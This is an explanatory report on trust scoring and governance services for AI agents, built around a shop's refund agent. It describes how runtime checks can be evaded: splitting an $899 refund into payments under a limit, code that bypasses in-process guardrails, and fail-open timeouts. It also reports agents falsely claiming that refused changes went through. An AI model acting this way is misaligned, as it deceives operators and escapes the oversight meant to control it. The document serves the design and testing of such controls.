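# Dynamic trust scoring and governance-as-a-service for AI agents

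## What agent trust scores and governance services are

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions such as sending a payment or editing a file with little or no human approval. An agent trust score is a number computed from the record of an agent's past actions and used to decide how much the agent may do next. The record usually comes from a governance service, which is separate software that checks the agent's actions against rules, records the results and may block an action that breaks a rule. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) describes a design that combines the two, and several others have followed.

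### One refund, from request to score

An online shop that lets an agent handle refunds is the agent's operator, the organisation that deploys it and answers for it. The law is partly unsettled on how far an operator must honour what its agent promises. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot, according to a social media post, gave a customer an 80% discount after an hour of persuasion, though it had no authority to offer discounts. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds and then found it cancelled.

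The refund agent works through software tools. An action is any step by which the agent affects something outside itself, usually a call to one of these tools. It doesn't need many tools. The simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) has seven, which fetch the customer's details, look up the order, read the refund rules, check eligibility, pay the refund, pass the case to a human and send the reply.

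The shop sets the agent's limits in policies, which are machine-readable rules that determine which actions the service allows, warns about or blocks. Under the refund agent's two policies, customers must request a refund within 14 days, and a manager must approve any refund above $500.

A customer returns an $899 laptop on the ninth day. The agent confirms who the customer is, finds the order, checks that the laptop qualifies and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. Before the tool runs, the call goes to the enforcement point, where the governance service allows or blocks each action. The service checks the call against both policies. The return date complies but the amount doesn't, so the service blocks the call, tells the agent why and puts the case in a manager's queue. The manager approves the refund the next morning.

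For each decision, the service also records which agent made the call, what it asked for, which policy applied and what happened. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) contains a sample log in which an entry for a support agent holds the customer's question, the name of the refund policy file and the agent's answer that the order falls outside a 14-day window. Some services turn each entry into a signed receipt, which carries a cryptographic signature that others can check. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent and the service both sign the receipt, and an outsider with the public keys can later replay the decision against the stored rules.

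The last step is to update the score. Real formulas are more elaborate, but suppose the shop simply uses the share of the agent's actions that broke no policy. Before the laptop refund, the agent had 200 recorded actions, of which 196 were clean, for a score of 0.980. The blocked refund makes it 196 out of 201, or 0.975. A clean action would have raised the score by only 0.0001, so at this level one violation cancels the gain from about fifty clean actions. The shop might also set a threshold at which the agent's permissions change. For example, the agent's limit might fall from $500 to $100 if its score drops below 0.97, which would take two more blocked refunds in a row.

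A violation is an action that the governance service judges to have broken a policy, and the service can judge wrongly. Even a correctly judged violation may mean only that the agent exceeded its own authority. The laptop's buyer was entitled to the money and got it, and nothing left the shop's account without approval. It is common to count such attempts as violations anyway. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company and graded what each model tried to do, although a gateway in front of the company's systems kept any change from taking effect. A more careful agent would have avoided the violation in the laptop case. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent with a $500 limit received an $899 refund request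 and opened a ticket for a billing administrator without trying to pay.

This kind of score doesn't measure whether the agent does its job. An agent that refused every refund would keep a perfect record under the shop's two policies. Sadon and colleagues found a similar pattern with Nova Pro, which was among the four models with the fewest violations but did its task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs, the worst result of the 19 models.

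The score also depends on which data the service has. In Mohammadi's support desk, the payment tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, much as a real one would, and the customer gets the same reply either way. An AI model given only the request and the reply could not tell faulty runs from clean ones when the fault left the reply unchanged. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model caught all 200 such faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. A service that reads only the conversation would therefore give a good score to an agent that skips its checks.

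### Why check repeatedly, and why from outside

Suppose the shop had instead tested the agent once, in March, and approved it for good. That test would have covered one combination of model, tools and inputs, which the shop may never run again. By September the model may have changed under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months, and found that none of nine model providers lets outsiders verify that the model on offer is the one in its published safety tests. The tools change too. Many agents reach them through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 such servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and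 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Much of this is rewording or routine migration. Tools can also change without a new version number, and *ProbeID* (2026) reports seven whose behaviour drifted while every server's recorded version stayed the same. Customers also keep bringing new inputs, some of them false. In one task set by Sadon and colleagues, a customer's comment on a support ticket stated that the company had already approved a 20% credit, when staff had refused it.

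The simplest way to add checks is to write the policies into the agent's own instructions, which greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke violations. The agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy, and in 13 to 15% with the policy in its instructions. A separately trained guard model that checked the calls from outside brought this down to about 8%. Instructions help less when the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested that condition and found that adding the rules cut violations from 95.3% of risky cases to 40.7%. The operator also can't rely on the agent's own account of events. Of the 2,304 completed runs that Sadon and colleagues graded, 290 contained a false claim about an action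 or a record, typically that a refused change had gone through.

None of this proves that the check must come from outside the agent. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) puts shop and airline rules in ordinary code within the agent program. When a simulated passenger demanded a refund on an uninsured basic-economy ticket and the model tried to cancel the booking, the code blocked the call. A separate service can add independence if a different team runs it, because the people who modify the agent then have no control over the check or the record. Outside guards can also reject legitimate requests, as the trained guard in *AgentPolicyForge* did with roughly 6 to 7% of them. If a service counts each such rejection as a violation, it wrongly lowers a well-behaved agent's score.

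### Identity, score and reputation

People often use the word "trust" to mean verified identity, a trust score, or reputation. Verified identity establishes who the agent is. A cryptographic credential can show that a refund call comes from the shop's agent and not from an impostor, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves. The trust score is based on the agent's recorded behavior. Reputation is what outsiders think of the agent, and it can easily conflict with the score. Customers would probably love a refund agent that paid every claim, even as its score fell sharply, and they might well resent one that kept strictly to the 14-day rule.

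*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an independent draft with no standing as an internet standard, keeps identity and score in separate fields. An agent with the strongest identity check may have a score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one with a weaker check may have 0.85. But the draft also allows the strength of the identity check and the opinion of other agents to count towards the score, which blurs the separation. In its sample record, the overall score is 0.78, although the agent has 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.95 for identity provenance. This matters most to a relying party, an organisation or agent that acts on a score issued by someone else. A payment company that saw only the 0.78 would think somewhat better of the agent's conduct than the record supports.

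*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines trust as one actor's stance towards another and trustworthiness as the property that justifies that stance. An agent can therefore be trusted without being trustworthy. Trust can rest on direct knowledge, a third party's word or inference from past behaviour, and according to the report, inference from behaviour can be manipulated. A trust score is an inference of this kind. When the shop buys the score from another company, it also relies on that company's word.

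### Older practices behind the idea

Agent trust scores take their basic mechanism from online reputation systems. On auction sites such as eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and the accumulated ratings help strangers decide whether to deal with them. An agent trust score replaces most of those opinions with logged decisions, which removes some of the noise of human ratings but makes the score depend on the logging.

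Credit scores contributed the idea of using a number as a forecast. Lenders use them because people with similar payment histories have repaid at known rates. Credit bureaus also showed that an outside company can collect the evidence and sell the scores, a model that Hood proposes for agents.

Zero trust is the computer security principle that no user or program gets access by default, wherever it sits in the network. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) credits the approach to John Kindervag and sums it up as "never trust, always verify". The framework adds that trust in an agent must grow out of demonstrated behaviour, and it lists automatic refunds "within limits" among the jobs for an agent that has already passed through more closely supervised stages. This conflicts somewhat with strict zero trust, which would check the agent's ten-thousandth refund as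 closely as its first, because a trust score is usually meant to relax some control for an agent with a good record. An operator can reconcile the two by checking every payment and using the score to adjust only the dollar limit.

### Two claims to test

Trust scoring assumes that past compliance predicts future compliance. Gaurav and colleagues state this assumption openly and, on that basis, interpret their score as a cautious estimate of the probability that the agent's next action will obey all the rules. The refund agent's score of 0.975 would then mean that about one action in forty will break a policy. A score is well calibrated if the behaviour it predicts matches what then happens. To check this, one can collect many actions by agents with scores near 0.975 and count the violations.

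An agent's past compliance may be a poor guide to its future conduct. If its 196 clean actions were all refunds under $50, the shop can infer little from them about how it will handle a $2,000 claim. If the agent's model changes, the score still reflects the old model's conduct. Compliance might even cause later violations. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with queues of ten items, some of them refunds, in which the agent correctly handled a permitted item early on and later met a similar one that it should have held back. The earlier correct decision induced violations. The task instructions did not state the approval limit, so the effect may well be weaker where they do. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a related scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and also gives them to customers who signed for their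 parcels.

The arrangement also depends on an outside service measuring compliance reliably. The service has to see every action that matters, judge it correctly and keep an accurate record. The shop will often depend on a governance provider, a separate organisation that operates the service or issues the scores. Signatures protect a score against tampering after the provider has issued it, but they don't stop the provider from issuing a wrong one. Hood concedes in the draft that a compromised issuer can give any score to any agent under its authority, and that the protocol cannot prevent this.

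## Placing the governance service between the agent and its tools

An operator setting up a governance service has to decide where to place it and what rules to give it. Governance-as-a-Service (GaaS) is a good design to start from because Gaurav and colleagues describe the whole path from a proposed action to a log entry.

### The GaaS design step by step

GaaS sits between the agents and whatever they act on, such as a database, a trading system or a human reader. It needs no access to the model's weights, prompts or memory and no cooperation from the agent, so an operator can put it in front of a model that someone else built.

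The agent proposes an action, and GaaS intercepts it before it takes effect. A checker compares the action with every active rule. People write these rules in JSON, and a loader tests the files for errors before they go live. If the action breaks a rule, an enforcement engine updates the agent's trust score, which depends on the number, type and severity of its violations. The engine then allows the action, issues a warning, blocks the action or passes it to a human, and GaaS logs the decision. In one sample log entry, a writing agent has broken rule R5, which forbids phrases that fake compliance. The violation has a severity of 0.7, the agent's score drops from 0.82 to 0.78, and the engine issues a warning.

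GaaS has three types of rule. Coercive rules set hard limits, normative rules cover conduct that deserves a warning, and mimetic rules describe good practice, such as giving an essay a conclusion. If an action breaks several rules at once, the strictest response applies. The paper is inconsistent about how GaaS enforces coercive rules, so anyone who builds on it has to choose between two versions. In the main text, GaaS blocks every breach whatever the agent's score. In a decision table in the appendix, it only warns an agent with a high score and lowers the score, so the action could still go through.

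One of the published rules, with a field left out for brevity, looks like this:

```
{
  "id": "R1",
  "description": "No hate speech",
  "pattern": "racist|hate|discriminate",
  "type": "coercive",
  "severity": 0.9
}
```

The vertical bars mean "or", so the rule fires on any text that contains one of the three strings, even inside a longer word. "Whatever" contains "hate", so a refund agent that wrote "we can pay you back by whatever method you used" would trigger a hate-speech violation of severity 0.9, and its trust score would fall. An essay about the repeal of racist housing laws would also trigger the rule. But a paragraph in favour of racism and discrimination could pass, because neither "racism" nor "discrimination" contains any of the three strings.

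Matching whole words only would easily fix "whatever", and a longer list would catch more forms of each word, but neither change would let a pattern distinguish an insult from a report about an insult. Text patterns work much better on things with a fixed form, such as a card number or the name of a forbidden tool. A GaaS rule can also use a true-or-false condition instead of a text pattern. Most of the trading rules in the paper are conditions of this kind, such as no position above 5% of the portfolio's net value and no purchases when cash is below $500. The shop's $500 refund limit could also be written as a condition, and a computer can apply it without error as long as the amount is correct.

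This method seems unable to enforce some other rules in the GaaS set. Two of the coercive rules forbid plagiarism and invented facts, and nobody can recognise an invented fact from the form of the text. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes a test for which rules belong in a live check. The service must be able to observe the event before it happens, the rule must give a definite answer, the business must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must be too late to help. The refund limit meets all four conditions. A ban on invented facts fails the second, so an operator would do better to handle it through review or the design of the agent.

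### Where the check can sit

An operator can put the same check in at least five places. The choice matters most if the agent is compromised, meaning an attacker controls it, for example through instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads and follows.

| Location | Data that reaches the check | What it can block | Added delay | Could a compromised agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
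| Library inside the agent's process | Tool calls with their details, plus any internal data the developer passes on | Calls that go through the library | Under 0.1 ms for a simple rule | Yes, if the agent can run code in that process |
| Separate process beside the agent (a "sidecar") | The agent's outgoing calls | Calls that go through the sidecar | One hop within the machine | Not easily, but it may find a way around |
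| Network gateway | Outgoing calls from many agents | Calls that go through the gateway | A network round trip, often 1–10 ms, and more under load | Not easily, but it may find a way around |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections, without their purpose | Any of these, including programs that a tool starts | Varies | Only by breaking the operating system's own protection |
| Provider's cloud | Whatever the agent platform sends, often including the chat history | The tool call about to run | Up to one second in Microsoft's Copilot Studio | No, but the platform has to send every call |

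The library has attracted the most criticism. Microsoft's free, open-source Agent Governance Toolkit has a policy engine that developers add to the agent program. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agent and the engine then share one process (a single running program with its own memory). Any code in that process can change the loaded policies, skip the check or call a tool directly. The same objection applies to KYA (Know Your Agents), an open-source trust layer described in *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), because its core also runs inside the agent's process.

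How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. The refund agent has seven fixed tools. An attacker who fools its model can make it request bad refunds, but none of the seven tools can reach the policy engine's memory. But an agent that writes and runs its own code could in principle write code that bypasses its own guardrails, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. A malicious software package in the same process could also bypass them, without involving the model.

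Microsoft largely concedes the point. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", not operating-system or hardware isolation. It recommends adding other layers around the toolkit, including containers and network restrictions that catch an agent trying to escape. The engine can also run outside the agent's process, as a sidecar in its own container next to the agent's, according to the Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026). The criticism is therefore fair to the toolkit as a library but weaker against the toolkit as a whole.

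A sidecar protects the rules from tampering, but an agent that still holds the key to the payment system can bypass the sidecar and pay directly. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker but could skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check. For the shop, enforcement would mean that only the gateway holds the payment company's key and the agent has no other way to send money.

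AgentKernel, the rival design from Zou and colleagues, also fails if the agent keeps a route outside the system, as they acknowledge. It combines a check on the meaning of an action with a check by the operating system. A check on a tool's inputs can't control what the tool does once it is running, such as starting another program. The operating system can stop that program, but it can't distinguish a legitimate file change from one prompted by a planted false memory. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel therefore uses the agent's identity, its permissions and the sources of its information to work out which requests the tool may make to the operating system. It then installs that list inside the Linux kernel, where the list also applies to any programs the tool starts. Zou and colleagues say that they haven't yet formally proved the guarantees, that the kernel technique has limited support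 on macOS and Windows, and that parts of the check rely on language models whose resistance to attack is unknown. I wouldn't treat AgentKernel as a tested replacement, but its premise that neither check is enough alone seems sound.

Every location also has blind spots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway can't enforce rules on the model's reasoning, on what the agent reads from its memory, or on what it does inside a sealed environment for running code. The operating system can detect that the refund agent has opened an encrypted connection to the payment company, but it can't see that the refund is for $899. It can also check the state of the machine. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rules that let an action run only on a machine in an approved state, with a delay that varies because some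 answers are ready in advance and others need a live check.

Most of the published delay figures come from the systems' own developers. The figure of under 0.1 milliseconds comes from Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, and Microsoft says on its limitations page that this covers only rule evaluation. For a single agent in a single process, that is the full overhead. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, mostly for cryptography and the network. Keeping records can take longer than making decisions. Quadri's scoring function took a median of 0.11 milliseconds, while saving one event to a PostgreSQL database took 7.3 milliseconds. Gaurav and colleagues say they still need to measure delay.

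*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) reports a median reaction time of 340 milliseconds for a central gateway and 127 milliseconds for its own distributed design. It measures these times from when the record of a step closes, so they may differ from how long a customer waits. Delays of this size would hardly matter for a refund agent, because the language model usually takes longer to produce its answer, but they could matter a great deal for an agent that makes thousands of small calls.

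An outside service isn't always worth the effort. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) proposes such a service but reports that the governed version of an agent needs several times as much code as the ungoverned one. It recommends checks inside the process when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties, and will never have to prove its conduct to anyone else. The refund agent has a small, fixed set of actions, but it deals with customers. If the shop wants a payment company to rely on the agent's trust score, the shop will also need evidence that the agent's own program couldn't have altered.

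### Rules that need the whole sequence

Suppose the refund agent, blocked from paying $899, pays $450 and then $449 on the same order. Each payment is under the $500 limit, so a service that judges one call at a time allows both. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a larger case, in which an agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers of $1,000 to stay within a cap. An agent may do this without intending to deceive, simply because it found a way to finish the task that no rule forbids.

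Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't connect an agent's separate actions. If the policy lets an agent read a database and also post to Slack, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel. Microsoft says it is building policies that cover sequences of actions.

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general framework for such rules, which they call policies on paths. A path is the sequence of steps that the agent has taken so far in a task. Each policy *j* is a function

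π<sub>j</sub>(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the operator's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. An ordinary permission check uses only A and the type of action. In the refund example, a limit on single payments gives 0 for the second payment, because $449 is below $500. A limit on the total per order looks up the earlier $450 in P, adds the two and gives 1. If a different agent had made the first payment, it would appear only in Σ.

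The service doesn't have to reread the whole history at every step. It can keep a few running values, such as the total refunded on each order, whether a human has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has touched. To combine the policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

v = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub>(1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

which is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, if the policies are independent. Small doubts add up quickly under this formula. Ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a combined value of 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The values also need to be real probabilities for the result to mean anything. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells a system based on the framework, and the paper acknowledges that this system treats the values as marks of severity that nobody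 has yet compared with actual violation rates. The paper contains no experiments.

Pathak and Jain provide some evidence that sequences matter. They built an online shop with five agents and planted 25 violations in each of ten runs. In one kind of violation, an order agent passes a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable by itself. Checks at the boundary of each agent prevented 78.8% of the planted violations, a central gateway prevented 89.4%, and their own design, which tracks data from agent to agent, prevented 98.3%. They ran the competing systems without the tracking data, so the comparison probably shows the value of that data more than the quality of any particular system.

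Some sequence rules can be enforced more simply. Forrester describes products that tie each payment to an invoice number and accept only one payment per invoice. The shop could do the same with order numbers, without the service having to infer what the agent is planning. Like path policies, this works only for sequences that someone has anticipated. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent can hide many actions inside one step if that step runs a script.

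### Detection rates in the developers' own tests

Gaurav and colleagues compared GaaS with three alternatives on their own simulated writing and trading tasks. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful actions that the system blocked.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter with 160 terms and phrases | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3 model trained to follow written principles | 0.84 | 0.80 |
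| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GaaS | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The comparison favours GaaS in at least one respect, because its rules were written for the tasks in the test. OpenAI's moderation service checks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and has no category for a trade that exceeds a position limit. The paper's text also doesn't include the number of actions in the test.

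A precision of 0.95 may not carry over to ordinary use, where violations are rarer. If half the test actions were harmful, a system with these results wrongly blocked about 4.7% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 real actions were harmful, it would catch 90 of them and wrongly block about 470 of the other 9,900, so only about one block in six would be correct. The exact figure depends on the mix of actions in the test, but precision falls as violations become rarer.

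Gaurav and colleagues also attacked GaaS with three types of input that disguised a forbidden request, using 100 of each. Between 35% and 50% got through, depending on the type. After they patched the rules, between 10% and 20% of the same inputs did. The improvement shows that they could repair known weaknesses, but new attacks might well succeed more often.

Quadri tested KYA with 1,200 attack attempts from PyRIT and Garak, two tools for testing AI systems, and reports that it detected 1,068 of them, or 89%. This count includes attempts that KYA only flagged as well as those it blocked. Flagged actions still run, so KYA stopped fewer than 89% of the attempts if it only flagged some of them. Most of the 132 misses were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which fits the general difficulty with sequences. Quadri works at Veldt Labs, which develops KYA, and presents the 89% as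 a measure of one component, not the whole system. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't show how often KYA flags harmless requests.

### When the service is down

If the governance service stops responding, the agents can either stop (failing closed) or carry on unchecked (failing open). Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks. *Five Primitives* takes the same view, arguing that a service that fails open protects the operator only when nothing is wrong. It acknowledges that the governance service must then be as reliable as the most critical system it governs.

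Pathak and Jain measured a related trade-off by feeding forged records to their system. The system let through 18.4% of the forgeries when it failed open and 1.3% when it failed closed. But failing closed reduced availability by 8.2% because the system refused high-risk operations it couldn't verify. They reserve failing closed for high-risk operations, which made up 18% of the total. The shop could similarly let the agent look up orders during an outage but not pay refunds.

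Commercial products have had more permissive defaults. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can ask an outside security service to approve each planned action. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported that if the service did not answer within one second, the agent treated the action as approved. Anyone able to slow the service down could have bypassed the check. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* now describes a setting that lets the operator choose whether to allow or block an action when the answer is late. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit denies actions when a check produces an error, but it allows every action if the developer forgets to load any policies, and its dashboard may still describe the agent as governed.

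Outages also affect the trust score. If actions go ahead unchecked during an outage, they are never recorded, so the score omits the period when the agent had the most freedom. If the service instead blocks everything, it must not count those blocks as violations.

### What data leaves the operator

A service in a provider's cloud tends to need a lot of data to judge an action well. Microsoft says Copilot Studio sends the outside checker the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool's details and inputs, and the identifiers of the agent, the user and the customer organisation. When the checker is Microsoft's own Defender, it also receives the outputs of earlier steps. For the refund agent, the data could include the customer's address and everything the customer has written in the chat.

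KYA instead keeps the raw prompts and answers with the customer and sends only aggregated data to the vendor. This protects privacy, but it prevents the vendor from re-examining an individual judgement that looks wrong. Running the service locally doesn't remove the privacy problem, since the log itself contains the sensitive data that the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the log in two, with the decisions open to auditors and the content of each step under tighter control.

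### Who writes the rules, and who may relax them

Providers generally supply example rules and leave operators to adapt them. Microsoft's toolkit comes with sample rules, but mosiddi warns that operators must review and adapt them before use and shouldn't consider any built-in set exhaustive. Kaptein and colleagues propose giving compliance staff a library of templates, so that they could choose, say, which actions need approval without writing code. They also recommend running each new rule in a mode that only records what it would have done. Running rule R1 this way for a day would probably have exposed the problem with "whatever".

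A provider with many customers also has to decide how much each can change the shared rules. KYA lets customers tighten the rules but never loosen them. It assigns risk points to an agent for things like its tools and the data it handles, and more points mean stricter treatment. The software requires a customer's number of points, W<sub>t</sub>, to be at least the provider's default, W<sub>0</sub> (W<sub>t</sub> ≥ W<sub>0</sub>). In Quadri's example, the default for personal data is 12 and a customer raises it to 30. Setting it to 10 would produce an error.

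The same check applies when the vendor sends customers a recommended change. KYA first verifies the vendor's signature and the expiry date, then rejects any change that would make a customer's rules looser than the default. Unless configured otherwise, it then waits for the customer's approval. Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could therefore recommend rules that are too strict, but couldn't use this channel to make a customer's rules looser than the default.

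Customers can't lower the provider's default standard, which helps relying parties. A payment company that accepts KYA scores from a hundred shops knows that none of them has weakened the standard to improve its agent's score. But the provider's own administrators can still lower it. The rule also makes mistakes in the default hard to correct. A shop whose agent loses points for a harmless action can't fix the problem itself, and the provider may have to keep the defaults loose enough for its least risky customer.

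### What companies sell

The products on sale in 2026 mostly check tool calls for signs of attack or misuse. Several, including CrowdStrike's and Zenity's, plug into Copilot Studio. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* advertises a service that blocks agents from sending sensitive data to unauthorised recipients. These descriptions come from the vendors and don't establish how well the products work.

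Forrester, a market research firm, finds a wider range of approaches. Some vendors confine the agent to a process designed by humans or don't let it plan at all, which gives tight control but removes much of the reason for having an agent. Others inspect the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, control its access to passwords and tools, or give it an identity with limited permissions and a responsible human. A few watch for behaviour that drifts from the usual pattern and stop the agent partway through its task. Forrester concludes that no single vendor covers everything and advises buyers to combine products. It also warns that an agent bought from another company may not reveal its plan or reasoning, leaving the operator little to check.

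Microsoft's toolkit keeps a trust score for each agent from one session to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but none of these approaches centres on such a score. The drift detectors assign scores only within a session.

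## Deciding which agent a score belongs to, from registration to retirement

A trust score that lasts from one session to the next has to stay attached to the right agent. This is difficult because an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and tools without changing its name. Before the governance service records any actions, the operator should register an identifier, an accountable owner, a stated purpose and a fingerprint of the agent's definition.

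### Registering the agent

No other program should share the agent's identifier. Suppose the shop's refund agent and a nightly bookkeeping script use the same key to reach the payment system. The log then shows which key was used for each payment but not which program made it, so the script's mistakes can lower the agent's score. Such mix-ups are easy to make at scale. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine identities (agents, automated workflows, access keys) to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1.

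The owner is the person or team that answers for the agent and receives its alerts. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, most organisations can't say who is responsible when one of their AI systems causes harm. KYA, Quadri's trust layer, adds up an agent's risk points, multiplies the total by 1.15 if the agent is high-risk and has no owner, and caps the risk score at 100. Hood's draft has a separate field for the owner. Before an agent may take part in financial transactions, the draft also requires a cryptographic check at registration, such as proof that the registrant controls the company's web domain.

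The purpose has to be specific enough for software to check. A person can infer from "handles refunds" that the agent shouldn't export the customer list, but a service needs a list of permitted tools and data. KYA counts any call to a tool outside the list as misbehaviour. Even with a complete list, an agent may combine permitted tools and data in a way that goes beyond its task.

### Fingerprinting the definition

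An agent's definition is everything the operator sets, including the model, the instructions and the tools. KYA fingerprints the definition by writing its relevant fields in a fixed format and running them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one.

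Quadri counts 18 fields, though the list in the paper has 19. They include the model's name, the instructions, the permitted and forbidden tools, the types of data the agent handles, the level of human supervision and the other agents it may delegate to. KYA leaves out counters and timestamps, which change without altering the agent. The list also omits the owner and the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. Operators who consider those important would have to track them separately.

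When the shop approves the refund agent, KYA stores the agent's definition with its hash, which the shop can sign. KYA later hashes the current definition and compares the two hashes. If they match, it reports no change. Otherwise, it retrieves the approved definition, lists the fields that differ, logs the result and requests an operator review. In Quadri's example, the hash stays the same for 17 days and changes on day 18, when someone edits the instructions without a review.

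The comparison covers only what the operator has declared. Quadri acknowledges that it misses a new version of the model under the old name, a tool that starts returning different data, and changes in the documents an agent consults. The ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall traced under the name "deepseek-chat" would all have had the same fingerprint. KYA does catch one gap between declaration and practice. It records how much human supervision each run had, so it flags an agent that the shop registered as partly supervised but that runs alone 90% of the time.

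### Starting scores

A new agent has no track record, so Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* bases its first score on how the agent arrived.

| How the agent arrived | Starting score (0–1,000) | Microsoft's reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has a cryptographic identifier and a verified sponsor | 600 | Standard tier, but it must prove itself |
| It comes from an older system | 500 | It needs a baseline period |
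| It has an identifier but no sponsor | 450 | It needs verification |
| It was already running when someone discovered it | 200 | Untrusted until the operator registers it |
| A trusted agent created it | 0.7 × the parent's score | It inherits trust, but less of it |

These are judgements about paperwork, and the guide gives no data on how often each kind of agent goes wrong. They also fit poorly with the guide's scoring formula. A missing sponsor lowers the score at registration by 150 points, but an unverified sponsor lowers it by only 15 under the formula, which takes 100 points off an identity component weighted at 15%.

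An agent created by another agent starts at 0.7 times its parent's score, so starting scores shrink with each generation. Suppose the refund agent starts at 600 and creates a helper to read receipts, which creates another to translate them. The receipt reader starts at 0.7 × 600 = 420, which puts it on probation with read-only access. The translator starts at 0.7 × 420 = 294, just inside the lowest tier (0 to 299), where Microsoft recommends blocking the agent or confining it to a sandbox. An agent *n* generations below a parent with score *s* starts at *s* × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>. A grandchild can't start in the standard tier, which begins at 500, because even an original agent with a perfect 1,000 gives it only 490. The original agent needs at least 613 to keep a grandchild out of the lowest tier.

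Some caution about long chains makes sense, because the agents at the end may have had no review. But the receipt reader's 420 is lower than the 450 that an unknown agent with no sponsor would get, and if the shop registered the same helper separately with a sponsor, it would start at 600. This gives operators a reason to hide the relationship. Agents at 600 may not be meant to create others at all, since the guide lists delegation among the typical capabilities of the top tier, which begins at 900.

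Hood recommends starting new agents in a neutral band from 0.40 to 0.60, where 0.50 means there is too little evidence for a better score. Issuers have some discretion within the band, so one could give a new agent 0.40 while another gives the same agent 0.60. A payment company with a threshold of 0.50 would then accept the agent only with the second issuer's score. KYA likewise starts its trust score at 50 out of 100. This score rises with good conduct and is separate from KYA's risk score.

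Each of these starting scores is better understood as a decision about how much to risk on an unknown agent, because none of them works as a forecast. If a score is the probability that the next action obeys the rules, as Gaurav and colleagues propose, then 0.50 would mean that a new agent breaks a policy half the time. An operator might well show "no record yet" beside the starting score until evidence accumulates.

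### When the record should carry over

KYA stores the trust score under the agent's identifier, not its fingerprint, so a changed definition triggers a review but apparently leaves the score unchanged. The operator then has to decide whether to keep the old record, discount it, reset the score to a starting value, or test the agent again before restoring its permissions. Microsoft has starting values for migrated and re-registered agents but no rule for an agent whose model changes.

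The choice matters most for agents with long records. Suppose the refund agent has 2,000 recorded actions, of which 1,960 are clean, for a score of 0.980, and its refund limit falls if the score drops below 0.97. The shop then installs a model that breaks a policy in one action out of ten. If the shop keeps the old record at full weight, the agent will take about 286 more actions, about 29 of them violations, before its limit falls. If the shop counts each old action as a tenth of an action, the score still starts at 0.980, so the discount doesn't immediately penalize a well-behaved agent. But with the new model, the score drops below 0.97 after about 29 actions, three of them violations.

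The right choice depends on what changed. The last column below is a judgement, since no standard settles the matter.

| Change | Does KYA's fingerprint change? | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
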